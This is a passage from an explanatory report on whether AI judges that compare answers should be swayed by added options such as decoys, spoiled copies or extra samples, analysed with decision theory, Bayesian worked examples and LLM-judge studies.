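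Violating IIA can therefore lead to the same kind of loss as a cycle, but only under two further assumptions. One is that the judge, when it considers the vendor's first offer, compares only the two results it expects. If it treats D as part of the menu from the start, it may prefer B, refuse to pay and switch to B for free. *On Money Pumps* (2001) proves more generally that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions, including IIA, and still be invulnerable to money pumps.

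The other assumption is that A is worth the same whether or not D is on the menu. If D made A less valuable, the company would get something for its $20, namely A without D on the menu. The money pump cannot establish premise 1, because it relies on A being the same outcome in both menus.

### The last apple and the second-largest slice

The economist Amartya Sen gave examples in which an option's value does depend on the other options available. In one that Bhattacharyya and colleagues discuss, a party guest chooses from a tray of several pears and one apple. The guest takes a pear, because it is impolite to take the only fruit of its kind. If the tray had held a second apple, the guest would have taken an apple, even though the second apple doesn't make the first one taste any better.

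In *Choosing and Describing*, Neumann (2007) discusses Sen's example of a person who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Offered a small and a medium slice, this person takes the small one. When the host adds a large slice, they take the medium one.

Neither choice is foolish, because the guest cares about both the fruit and the act of taking it from this tray. The guest has learned nothing new about apples or pears, so premise 2 holds and premise 1 fails. The guest might pay a little to reach the tray first, while it still has two apples, and that would not be exploitation.

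Such choices can have reasons other than manners. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe an arbitrator who settles a dispute by considering how far each side falls short of the best result it could have had. If one side's best result becomes impossible, the arbitrator may change the settlement, even though the original one is still available.

In another case, a reader buys the government's newspaper when several others are on sale. The government then bans every paper except its own and one that supports the government, and the reader stops buying newspapers. The official paper is still available, but buying it would now mean going along with the ban.

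Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes from such cases that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as objectives, values or norms. Sen (2012), in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, accepts that there are practical reasons for using consistency conditions but argues that any defence of them must refer to something external.

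If Sen is right, we cannot tell from a judge's verdicts alone that the judge has made an error. Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain that when choices violate a consistency condition, either the choices don't fit the chooser's aims or the observer's description of the options leaves out something the chooser cares about. Someone who only observes the choices can never fully rule out such an omission, because there is no limit to what a chooser might care about.

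### Redescribing the options

Neumann replies that Sen's examples depend on incomplete descriptions. The cake eater follows a rule about where a slice ranks by size, so "the medium slice" and "the small slice" do not fully describe the options. A good description should include every fact the person needs to apply the rule. It can mention that a slice is the largest on the plate, but calling it "the rude slice" would put the norm itself into the description. Neumann argues that the inconsistencies disappear once the descriptions are adequate.

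The same method works for the apple. The guest prefers taking an apple when another remains to taking a pear when others remain, and prefers either to taking the only apple on the tray. Changing the fruit on the tray changes which of these options are available, but not how the guest ranks them.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues turn this into a general procedure. They replace each option with a pair made up of the option and the group of menus in which choosing it is the same act by the chooser's criteria. For example, all trays with exactly one apple might form one group, and all trays with more than one apple might form another. They prove that choices that obeyed Chernoff's condition before this change still obey it afterwards, while some choices that violated it no longer do.

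Redescription can also remove an apparent cycle. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) studies people who care about what the option they passed up would have given them. In its simplest example, a choice is worth 1 if it turns out better than the alternative and 0 otherwise. The invented figures below show how this leads to a cycle. Each investment has three equally likely returns, and the investments' returns are independent.

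| Investment | Possible returns | Average | Chance of beating the next investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2%, 4% or 9% | 5% | 5 in 9 (against B) |
| B | 1%, 6% or 8% | 5% | 5 in 9 (against C) |
| C | 3%, 5% or 7% | 5% | 5 in 9 (against A) |

An investor who wants only to beat the alternative prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This investor applies one rule throughout, and treats "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" as different outcomes. The preferences look inconsistent if we consider only returns.

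However, redescribing the options can excuse any choice. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider what happens if an option's description always includes the whole menu. No option then appears in two menus, so no choice can violate Chernoff's condition, and the condition can't be used to find errors. The router judge could switch from A to B because of the muddled copy, a spelling mistake in the copy or the day of the week, and a detailed enough description would make all these choices consistent.

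Gustafsson faces the same problem with cycles, since the candidate could claim that a professorship with a $20 loss is a different outcome when the candidate could have kept the post for free. He limits such redescription by counting two outcomes as the same if rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. Gustafsson allows this person to care about cowardice, but not about the mere fact that the alternative was different. Staying at home without being a coward therefore counts as one outcome, whatever the alternative was.

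This limit restores some of the requirement's force, but only for someone who already has a view about what may reasonably matter. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore think redescription supports Sen's thesis. An observer has to know about the guest's manners before they can count taking the only apple as a different option from taking one of two. Neumann's method shows how to state a consistency requirement once the aims are known, but it can't be used to determine the aims.

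### What the judge's task allows

This problem is easier to solve for an AI judge than for a party guest. An economist has to guess what a guest cares about, whereas a developer can decide what a judge should value and write it in the prompt. D's presence is then a legitimate part of B's description only if the task makes it relevant. A judge also only reports which answer is better and takes nothing for itself, so norms about taking things from other people don't normally apply.

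A useful test from Bhattacharyya and colleagues is whether someone can state the criterion without mentioning the menu. The table applies this test to some common judging tasks, on the assumption that the added answer gives no information about A or B.

| Task | Does the criterion refer to the other answers? | Can an added answer properly reverse A and B? |
|---|---|---|
| Is this answer correct? | No | No |
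| Which answer is the clearest? | No | No |
| Give each answer a percentile within the group | Yes | No, although the percentiles can change |
| Which answer differs most from the others? | Yes | Yes |
| Which answer takes the middle position? | Yes | Yes |

Premise 1 plainly holds for correctness. If a student asks for the boiling point of ethanol, adding a third answer can't make a wrong figure right. For clarity, adding an answer can change which one is clearest, but it doesn't change how clear A and B are, so it shouldn't change their order.

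The instruction "pick the most balanced of these" is ambiguous. Suppose a judge compares summaries of a political dispute, and a careful reader has rated their slant from −10 to +10, where 0 favours neither side. One summary has a slant of −2 and another +5. If balance means closeness to 0, the first is more balanced whatever other summaries are included. If balance means having the middle position among the summaries, the developer has asked for a verdict that depends on the alternatives. Adding a summary at −6 puts the first in the middle, and adding one at +9 instead puts the second there.

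Balance can also mean a fair compromise between criteria. A judge might follow a rule like the arbitrator's, dividing each reply's mark on each criterion by the best mark any reply received on it, then picking the reply whose lower share is highest.

| Reply | Accuracy | Clarity | Lower share, F and G only | Lower share, with H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 80 | 50 | 83% | 50% |
| G | 60 | 60 | 75% | 60% |
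| H | 30 | 100 | – | 38% |

F wins when the judge sees only F and G. Adding H raises the best available clarity from 60 to 100, which makes F's clarity look much worse, so G wins. The forum post *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* uses a similar rule from bargaining theory to explain how a sensible person could violate IIA. Someone might choose a dinner party over a walk with a friend, but choose the walk when staying home alone is also an option. The post treats the person as an introvert and an extrovert bargaining with each other, and the walk is the fairest compromise when all three options are available.

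Even this rule does not justify every context effect. An added reply can change the order of F and G only if it scores higher than every existing reply on some criterion. An attraction decoy never does, because it is worse than its target on every criterion. If a judge's stated aim is a fair compromise, switching to G after a damaged copy of G is added would violate its own rule.

The hiring experiments by Valkanova and Yordanov are a clearer case of error. Their prompts stated the criteria and didn't ask how the candidates compared with the rest of the group, so the attraction effect they found can't be defended the way Sen defends the polite guest. The shopping questions in Itzhak and colleagues' study are harder to assess because they stated no criteria. A prompt that asks only which answer is "better" is also hard to assess, unless the developer has made clear what that means.

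A criterion that refers to the menu also lets whoever supplies the options steer the judge, even if the judge applies it perfectly. Someone supplying political summaries can decide which one is in the middle by adding an extreme one on either side. Someone can make G win by adding H, even though H is mostly inaccurate. A developer can often avoid this by replacing the comparison with a fixed standard. If the judge measured each reply against the maximum mark of 100 instead of the best mark on offer, G's lower share would be 60% and F's 50% in both menus, so adding H would not change the result.

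## What the set of options can tell a judge

Even when a fixed standard defines what a judge should value, the judge still has to estimate how well each answer meets it, and seeing another answer may improve that estimate. This is a second objection to the argument for a fixed ranking. Someone can accept that an answer's quality depends only on the request and the answer, and still hold that an added option can carry information about the others.

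### The diner and the frogs' legs

Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave the standard example in 1957. As Bhattacharyya and colleagues retell it, a restaurant's menu lists steak and fish, and a customer orders fish. The waiter then says the kitchen also has frogs' legs and fried snails, which the menu left out by mistake. The customer switches to steak. This customer likes steak best, but only if the kitchen can cook it properly. The customer also knows from experience that only good restaurants serve frogs' legs and snails.

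The customer switches from fish to steak because a belief about the restaurant has changed, while the customer's tastes have stayed the same. Suppose steak is worth 10 to the customer in a good restaurant and 2 in a bad one, while fish is worth 6 in either. If the customer thinks there is a 40% chance that the restaurant is good, steak is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 on average, so fish is the better order. Steak becomes better once the chance passes 50%, and the news about the frogs' legs raises it to 100%. The resulting switch violates both IIA and regularity.

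Sen calls this the "epistemic value of the menu", and *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) applies the phrase to the diner. Frogs' legs don't resemble steak and aren't an inferior version of it, so they fit none of the three classic decoy positions. They affect the diner's choice through what their presence on the menu indicates.

Adding an option can also be evidence against one already there. In a case that Bhattacharyya and colleagues take from Sen, a man invites a woman he met a few hours ago for coffee, and she accepts. He adds that they could also smoke marijuana, and she decides to go home. The coffee is the same as before, but she has learned something about him from the second offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a version with tea and cocaine.

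The diner judges the steak by its quality, and the menu affects only the diner's information about that quality. The polite guest's rule about the only apple is different because the rule itself refers to the available options.

A comment on *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* suggests a version of IIA that allows for learning. Once the chooser has considered A, B and C, their preference between A and B must not depend on whether C is on offer. The diner obeys this rule, because after hearing about the frogs' legs, the diner would order steak even if the kitchen had just run out of frogs' legs. The commenter could not think of a reasonable preference that breaks the revised rule, but the party guest's preference does, because taking the last apple is impolite even when the guest knows that someone has just taken the other one.

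### Inference from what shops sell

Wernerfelt (1995), in *A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect*, argues that fully rational shoppers could favour the middle option when a product is unfamiliar. They may not know what its figures mean or how much quality they need, but they may know how their tastes compare with other people's. If firms design their ranges to match what people want, someone with average tastes can infer that the middle product will suit them.

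*The Role of Inference in Context Effects* (Zettelmeyer, Prelec and Wernerfelt, 1997) measured how much of the context effect in people could be explained by inferences from the set of options. It used a *Hotelling line*, an economic model that places buyers and products on one line and assumes each buyer prefers the nearest product. Here the line runs from low price to high quality.

Suppose buyers are spread evenly from 0, for those least willing to pay for quality, to 100. A shopper who knows they are at 40 sees two unfamiliar pairs of headphones. They assume each pair is meant for half the market, which puts the pairs at 25 and 75, so they prefer the cheaper one. When a third, more expensive pair is added, they assume each is meant for a third of the market, which puts the pairs at about 17, 50 and 83. The shopper now prefers the middle pair to the cheapest because it is closer to 40.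 Everyone between 33 and 50 switches in the same way, so the share of buyers who prefer the middle pair to the cheapest rises from 50% to 67%.

The third pair can support this inference even if it is out of stock. In Simonson's experiment, a battery gained support when adding an unavailable battery made it the middle option, as inference predicts. But Simonson's explanation, that a middle option is easier to justify, fits the result equally well.

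Zettelmeyer and colleagues ran a standard context-effect experiment and also measured where people thought the available products lay on the line. From these beliefs they estimated the context effect that inference alone would produce. This estimate accounted for two-thirds of the average effect and about half of the variation between product categories. Even if inference did produce that much, a third of the average effect had some other cause. The calculation shows that people's beliefs could have produced most of the effect, but it does not show that people chose as they did because of those beliefs. Later experiments approach that question by measuring belief and preference together.

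Choices alone can't show whether a context effect is an error or legitimate sensitivity to the alternatives, because different mechanisms can produce the same choices. *Extending Compromise Effect Models* models the compromise effect using diminishing sensitivity to an attribute or loss aversion. It presents these as "as-if" models, meant to predict choices whatever mental process produces them.

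There is also evidence that inference about markets can't be the whole explanation. *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood et al., 2013) reports the attraction, compromise and similarity effects together in a simple perceptual task. The task involved no firms or personal tastes, so participants had no product range from which to infer what would suit them.

*Contextual Inference in Markets* (Kamenica, 2008) shows that when firms and consumers know different things, the range of products can give consumers useful information in a market equilibrium, where each side responds sensibly to the other. Both the compromise effect and *choice overload*, in which a large range puts buyers off, can then result from rational behaviour. But firms also respond to these inferences. A firm may introduce a "premium loss leader", an expensive product of needlessly high quality, because it increases demand for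 the firm's other products.

These explanations apply to an AI judge only if something connects the range of answers to what users want. A firm that sells headphones nobody wants loses money, so the range it sells is some guide to demand. A language model that writes answers of 100, 300 and 900 words is under no such pressure. The middle length may suit the average user if the writers know their readers, but not if a developer made the longest answer by telling the model to add padding.

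### A third solution that agrees with one of the others

Sampled answers can also carry another kind of information. For example, a judge might read two solutions to a mathematics problem, exactly one of which has the right final answer, and give A a probability of 0.55 and B a probability of 0.45. The judge then sees a third, badly written solution with the same final answer as B.

Suppose a solver who had seen neither A nor B wrote it. This solver reaches B's answer with probability 0.5 if B is right, and with probability 0.1 if A is right. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that B is right is:

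(0.45 × 0.5) / (0.45 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.1) = 0.225 / 0.28 ≈ 0.80

The judge should now choose B. Its standard is still correctness, and it would be wrong to ignore the evidence from the third solution. To an observer, this would look just like an attraction effect, since the third solution is worse written than B, has the same answer, and makes B win. The poor writing matters only if it suggests that the solver is less reliable than these figures assume.

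Now suppose that someone made the third solution by copying B and making the prose worse. It would have B's answer whether B was right or wrong, so the agreement is no evidence that B is right. B's probability should stay at 0.45, and the judge should keep choosing A. The three texts are the same in both cases and only the origin of the third differs, so an observer who has only the texts and the verdicts can't tell whether the switch is a mistake.

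The calculation is easier to adapt using odds. The odds of B against A start at 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. Evidence multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if B is right divided by the probability of the evidence if A is right. The table gives this ratio for several possible origins of the third solution, again with invented figures.

| Origin of the third solution | Chance of seeing it if B is right | Chance of seeing it if A is right | Likelihood ratio | B's new probability |
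|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent solver | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 0.80 |
| Supplier's pick from 5 independent solutions | 0.97 | 0.41 | 2.4 | 0.66 |
| Another sample from the model that wrote B | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.75 | 0.59 |
| Independent solver or copy of B, equally likely | 0.75 | 0.55 | 1.4 | 0.53 |
| Supplier's pick from 20 independent solutions | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 0.48 |
| Copy of B with spoiled prose | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.45 |

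If the judge can't tell whether the third solution is independent or copied from B, their matching final answers are also evidence of copying. A judge that starts out 50% confident that the third solution is a copy should raise this to 78% after seeing the match, because a copy always agrees with B and an independent solver often doesn't. The match still moves B slightly ahead of A.

A judge can work out such updates only if it knows, or can reasonably guess, where the answers came from. The usual judge prompt that Sun and colleagues describe includes nothing about who wrote the answers. The developer often has this information and could add it. The judge would need to know how reliable each answer's writer is, whether that writer had seen the other answers, whether any of the answers share a source, and how the answers were chosen for the menu.

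### Difficulty, standards and ambiguous requests

A group of answers can also help a judge interpret the task. Each of the following examples is invented.

Disagreement among independent answers suggests that a question is difficult. Suppose answer A gives a confident figure with no working, while answer B explains that the question lacks the data needed to answer it. If eight other solvers produce eight different figures, B's explanation becomes more believable, and the judge may reasonably switch from A to B. If all eight had agreed with A, the judge should have become more confident in A.

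Other answers also show what standard is achievable. A 300-word summary that covers four of a report's ten main points may look adequate until the judge sees another that covers nine in the same space. The judge may then lower the first summary's score. But the better summary gives it little reason to change how it ranks two weaker ones it had already read carefully, since both fall short of the same higher standard. If the judge's scores change but its ranking doesn't, the better summary has probably changed only its idea of what a 7 out of 10 means.

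When a request is ambiguous, the answers show how other readers understood it. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Georgia. Reply A gives Atlanta, the capital of the US state, and reply B gives Tbilisi, the capital of the country. If the other replies come from people who know the user, and most of them give Tbilisi, the judge has a good reason to prefer B. If they all come from one language model, they mainly show how that model interprets the question.

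The router example from the start of the report could work in the same way. If the third reply came from a support agent who knew the customer, its simple style might suggest that the customer is a beginner. B would then be a better choice than it first seemed, even though the third reply is poor. But if a developer produced the third reply by damaging B, it gives no information about the customer.

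In all these cases the judge treats the existence of an answer as evidence, so the answer's origin matters. Origin matters much less when an answer contains an argument that the judge can check. Suppose the third solution substitutes A's result into the original equation and shows that the two sides don't match. If the judge checks the steps and finds them correct, A is wrong no matter who wrote the third solution or why.

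### Several samples from one model

The answers an AI judge compares often come from a single model, as in GRPO, where one model generates the whole group. Two such answers may agree because they are right, or because the model made the same mistake both times.

In the mathematics example, a second independent solver who also reached B's answer would multiply the odds by 5 again and raise B's probability to 0.95. Raising it that far would be a serious error if the model that wrote B had produced both extra solutions. In the extreme case, a model gives the same answer to a question every time, so samples after the first add no evidence.

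Most cases lie between these extremes. The table assumes that the model repeats B's answer 70% of the time when that answer is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong, so one more sample with the same answer raises B's probability to 0.59. To use the agreement properly, a judge needs an estimate of how often the model repeats its mistakes. The judge can't get this estimate from the texts alone, but a developer could measure the rate on problems with known answers.

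If a listwise judge counts agreement within the group as evidence, it gives higher rewards to the model's most common answer, and training makes that answer more common still. Later groups will agree more often, but their agreement will be less informative because the rewards helped produce it. Even if the judge was right to learn from agreement at the start of training, it could end up rewarding a consistent mistake.

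### Options from someone with a stake in the result

A supplier who wants B to win has a reason to send the judge a spoiled copy of B, because B may look better beside it. *Abstract Argumentation and the Rational Man* (2019) describes a similar risk when one agent consults another. One agent proposes a seemingly minor addition to the options in order to change how the other ranks the existing ones. The paper suggests that the agent receiving the proposal may want to check for this.

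A supplier can mislead a judge without forgery by selecting among honest solutions. Suppose the supplier collects 20 independent solutions and shows the judge one that agrees with B if there is one. When A is right, each solution has only a 10% chance of reaching B's answer, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Because the supplier will nearly always have a solution that agrees with B, seeing one should raise B's probability only to 0.48. A judge that isn't told about the selection would raise it to 0.80.

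Work on retailing suggests that this is a practical problem. In *Competition for Context-Sensitive Consumers*, Apffelstaedt and Mechtenberg (2016) model shops that attract buyers with a cheap product, then arrange the options inside so that naive buyers switch to a more profitable one. Competition between the shops doesn't remove the practice in their model. Kamenica's result differs because the consumers in that model consider why the firm chose its range, so they can still learn something from it, whereas naive buyers don't foresee how the shop will change their preferences.

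A judge that ignored every added option would be safe from such tricks, but it would lose useful evidence. In the mathematics example, a judge that always chose A would be right 55% of the time. Suppose an independent solver reaches the right answer 50% of the time, the wrong candidate's answer 10% of the time, and an unrelated answer the other 40%. A judge that uses this solver's work would be right 72% of the time. But if a supplier always sends a spoiled copy of B and the judge mistakes it for independent work, the judge will always choose B and be right only 45% of the time.

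Trust therefore gains 17 percentage points when the third solution is independent and loses 10 when it is a copy. On these figures, trust helps on average as long as fewer than 63% of the third solutions are copies. But the share of copies is unlikely to stay fixed, because suppliers have more reason to send copies once they find that copies work. The developer can keep most of the benefit by collecting extra solutions from solvers it knows to be independent and telling the judge to treat the suppliers' entries only as candidates. A supplier could then still add a valid argument but could not create a false appearance of agreement.

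### Explanations invented after the fact

If information in the set of options can justify a change of verdict, a defender of the judge can always claim that the set contained such information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that making an exception to the consistency rules for sets that carry information risks becoming an "immunising defence" of those rules. It may be impossible to say which sets are exempt without relying on the same kind of rule.

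Kalai and colleagues show how easily a set of choices can be explained in this way. They allow the chooser several rankings, and count a choice as explained if the chosen option ranks first on its menu in at least one of them. On one interpretation, the menu gives the chooser information, and each ranking is the sensible one for a particular state of the world. The diner needs two rankings, one for menus with frogs' legs and one for menus without.

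With *N* options, *N* − 1 rankings can explain any pattern of single choices whatever. The proof is short:

- Take any option *b* that the chooser doesn't pick from the full menu.
- Give each other option its own ranking, with that option first and *b* second.
- If the chooser picks an option other than *b*, that option's own ranking explains the choice.
- If the chooser picks *b*, the menu must lack at least one option. The ranking that belongs to a missing option then puts *b* above everything available.

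Ten options form 1,013 menus of two or more, and nine rankings are enough to explain any set of verdicts on those menus, even random ones. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose looking for the smallest number of rankings that explains the verdicts. An explanation that needs only a few rankings is more meaningful because, as the number of options grows, almost all possible patterns of verdicts need one fewer ranking than there are options.

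They acknowledge that this count is crude. A diner who always orders the second-cheapest wine may believe that the cheapest is undrinkable, but explaining that pattern with 100 wines takes seven rankings. The count doesn't help in the router example either. Two rankings can explain any pattern of choices among three options, so the count can't distinguish the judge that switches to B because of a muddled copy from the diner who switches to steak.

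The diner's explanation is better because it rests on a claim that anyone can check without watching the diner choose, that only good restaurants serve frogs' legs. It also implies when the diner should not switch to steak, such as when the waiter says the frogs' legs came from the restaurant next door. An explanation of a judge's switch should likewise name the fact that the added answer revealed and a situation in which the same answer would have revealed nothing, such as when it is known to be a copy in the mathematics example. *What We Choose, What We Prefer* makes the related argument that any account of what people choose between must leave it possible to violate the consistency rules.

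The decoy's effect in Valkanova and Yordanov's hiring experiment is hard to explain as a response to information about the other applicants. The nursing decoy had more experience of patient care than of clinical decision-making, which suggests, if anything, that decision-making experience is scarce in the pool. That would favour the competitor, who had more of it than the target, yet the decoy moved both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 towards the target.

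## Judging with noisy scores or uncertain criteria

A third option can also change a sensible judge's verdict even when it reveals nothing about the user, the task or the facts. This can happen if the judge measures the quality of each answer imprecisely or doesn't know how much weight each criterion deserves.

### How a decoy can correct a noisy estimate

Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why contextual preference reversals maximize expected value*, argue that context effects can be the best response to noise. Their model's chooser picks among gambles, each with a chance *p* of winning an amount *v*. A gamble is worth *p* × *v* on average, but the chooser cannot calculate this exactly. It therefore combines two kinds of evidence:

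1. It makes a noisy estimate of each gamble's expected value.
2. It compares the gambles in pairs, noting which has the higher *p* and which has the higher *v*. These comparisons are sometimes wrong too.
3. It works out what each gamble is probably worth, given all these observations and the kinds of gamble it usually meets.
4. It picks the gamble that is probably worth most.

Adding a gamble creates new comparisons in step 2, which can change the chooser's conclusion in step 3 about the first two gambles.

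Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, give a simple version of the argument, in which the chooser knows only how three gambles rank on chance of winning and size of prize. The target has the best chance of winning, followed by the decoy and then the competitor. The competitor has the largest prize, followed by the target and then the decoy. The target beats the decoy on both attributes, so it must be worth more, but the competitor can come first, second or last in value. The target is worth more than the competitor in two of these three cases, so Farmer, Warren and colleagues put the probability that it is better at two-thirds. This assumes the three cases are equally likely. If chances and prizes are independent and spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the probability is five-sixths.

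The same reasoning works for a judge that adds up marks. Suppose marks for accuracy and clarity are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the judge knows only that reply A is more accurate and reply B is clearer. It should expect a gap of 33 points on each criterion, so neither reply has an advantage. Now add D, which is less accurate than both and falls between them on clarity. B is now the clearest of the three and A the least clear, so the expected gap on clarity rises to 50 points. A is still the most accurate and B is second, so the expected gap on accuracy falls to 25. B now has an 80% chance of having the higher total.

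A judge that has also estimated the totals directly must weigh this evidence against its own estimate. The marks' order alone suggests that B leads by 25 points, with a standard deviation of about 30. If we treat all the errors as normally distributed, the judge should switch to B whenever its own estimate of A's lead is below σ²/35, where σ is the standard deviation of that estimate's error.

| Typical error in the estimated lead (σ) | Largest estimated lead for A that D should overturn |
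|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 points | 0.7 points |
| 10 points | 2.9 points |
| 20 points | 11 points |
| 30 points | 26 points |

D is useful only as a check on the judge's own measurements. A judge that measures perfectly should never switch between A and B when D is added, because D provides no new information about either.

The calculation also assumes that D comes from the same range of answers as A and B and is independent of them. If a developer made D by slightly damaging B, as with the spoiled copy in the mathematics example, D would fall just below B whether or not B is better than A, so a judge should not switch because of it.

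In simulations, Howes and colleagues found that the full model produces attraction, compromise, similarity and phantom effects, even though it always picks the option with the highest expected value given its observations. They conclude that these effects are evidence that people use uncertain information well, not that they are irrational.

The compromise effect may not carry over to AI judges as easily as the attraction effect. A gamble's value is its chance of winning multiplied by its prize, so a very low figure for either makes the value low. If chances and prizes are evenly spread, a gamble that ranks second on both therefore has a two-thirds probability of beating either extreme. If a judge adds up marks rather than multiplying them, an answer that ranks second on both attributes has no advantage over either extreme.

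### When one option is clearly better

Most attraction experiments use a target and a competitor of about equal value, so people lose nothing by switching between them. Farmer and colleagues made one option better than the other. One pair offered a 12% chance of 83 points, worth about 10 points on average, and a 29% chance of 42 points, worth about 12. Each gamble was the target in half the trials. The 143 students were divided among three versions of the task. The table shows whether they chose an option significantly more often when it was the target.

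| How the options appeared | Equal value | 20% better | 100% better | 300% better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles as grids of coloured squares | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gambles in words and numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rectangles, with area as the value | No | Yes | No | Reversed |

The effect shrank as the gap grew, even in the first row, and some results at the larger gaps depend on leaving out people who often chose the decoy. In the last row, people picked the largest rectangle 98.6% of the time, so the reversal comes from a few careless choices.

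At a gap of 20%, the decoy led some people to choose the less valuable option. Its position gave no evidence about which option was better, because the experimenters had placed it beside each option equally often. People who followed it therefore lost points on average. This does not refute the noise theory, since a strategy that works with ordinary options can fail with options an experimenter has arranged.

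The decline with larger gaps fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because any small push towards the target would change close choices more often than clear ones. The theory has more trouble explaining earlier work, cited by Farmer and colleagues, in which time pressure reduced the attraction effect. Hurried estimates are presumably noisier, so the theory predicts a larger effect, unless people in a hurry also skip the comparisons between options.

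Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, tested for a direct link between context effects and good choices. They gave 150 students gambles and another 51 students rescue plans with the same numbers, such as a 40% chance of saving 25 people or a 30% chance of saving 33. Each student saw the same two options twice, with the decoy next to a different one each time. Students chose the option next to the decoy both times in 15% of the pairs of gambles and 20% of the pairs of rescue plans. With gambles, students who switched in this way more often also chose options with a higher average value. With rescue plans, there was no such relationship, possibly because nearly everyone scored close to the maximum.

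Hao and Lewis describe this analysis as exploratory, and the link between switching and higher scores may partly result from how the two were measured. The two main options in each pair were worth almost the same, so students could lose much value only by choosing the decoy, which did not count as a switch. Careless students, who would choose the decoy more often, would therefore have lower scores and fewer switches even if switching helped nobody.

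Their later experiments described some attributes in words, and the decoy effect appeared clearly in only some scenarios. In one, people decided which robber to release from an overcrowded jail. The researchers assumed that robbing to help a sick child is more forgivable than robbing to help a sick parent. For anyone who thinks the opposite, the intended decoy is better than the target. A simulation that used people's own rankings reproduced part of the variation between scenarios. Written answers have the same problem, because a reply is a decoy only if the judge agrees that it is worse than the target.

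### Whether AI judges make the right kind of errors

AI judges make random errors. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same pair, and for one pair 56% did. Since the order of the answers changed from trial to trial, some of these differences are order effects. Making the models' output as predictable as possible reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it.

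Random errors can also make a judge look more sensitive to the menu than it is. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had two Llama 3 models rank three written answers, then replaced one answer and asked again. The order of the other two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and on whether the replaced answer came first or last. The larger model reversed the order less often. Without repeated rankings of an unchanged menu for comparison, it is unclear how many of these reversals the new answer caused.

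Other errors are systematic. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared 12 AI judges with people on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Ten of the judges chose the longer answer more often than people did, and most judges favoured answers from their own model family. A majority vote among the five best judges agreed with people slightly less well than the best judge did alone, so the judges' errors did not simply cancel out.

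The argument of Howes and colleagues requires comparisons between attributes to add information to the value estimates, so it is weaker when the comparisons and estimates share the same errors. For example, a judge that mistakes length for thoroughness will overrate a long answer both when it scores the answer and when it compares its thoroughness with that of a short one. The position of a third answer then reflects the same bias and does not correct it.

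The hiring experiments described earlier fit the noise theory poorly for another reason. The nursing candidates' years of experience mirrored each other, so a judge doesn't need a decoy to work out that the totals are equal. It might still be unsure how experience translates into skill.

A developer can reduce random error without adding an option. If a judge's errors are independent from run to run, averaging four runs halves σ. In the table above, cutting the error from 20 points to 10 reduces the lead that D should overturn from 11 points to 2.9. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that averaging five scores per answer raised a judge's accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two answers when they were close gave 51.0% accuracy with fewer than eight scores per question instead of 20.

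### Scoring answers separately or comparing them

If comparisons help a noisy judge, its verdicts should be more accurate when it sees the answers together. The classifier Jev, for example, was 8.7 percentage points less accurate when it assessed each label separately. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) cites earlier evidence that pairwise verdicts match human preferences better than separate scores do.

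Landesberg measured the difference by *recovery*, which is how much of the possible improvement over random choice a judge achieves. A judge that chooses at random gets 0%, and one that always chooses the best answer gets 100%.

| Task | Judge | Recovery with separate scores | Recovery with pairwise verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of two, 7,000 pairs | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Best of four, 100 prompts | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |
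| Best of four, 40 prompts | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

In the first test, pairwise judging helped mainly by breaking ties. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so 60% of the pairs tied, compared with only 4% when it compared the answers directly. Among pairs with tied scores where one answer was in fact better, direct comparison picked the better one 78.5% of the time, so it often detected differences that the scores did not show.

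With four answers, separate scoring did better than pairwise judging, even though the pairwise judge compared every pair and used about twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and the 40 prompts may be unusual, since GPT-5's recovery with separate scores was 79.8% on them but only 21.0% on 5,000 other prompts with four answers each. A less complete set of comparisons on 3,741 prompts favoured pairwise judging by 51.3% to 20.7%. The advantage of pairwise judging is therefore well supported for two answers, but the evidence for larger groups is mixed.

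A better judge may also need comparison less. On a shared set of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2's recovery with separate scores was 69.4%, compared with 18.6% for Llama 3.3.

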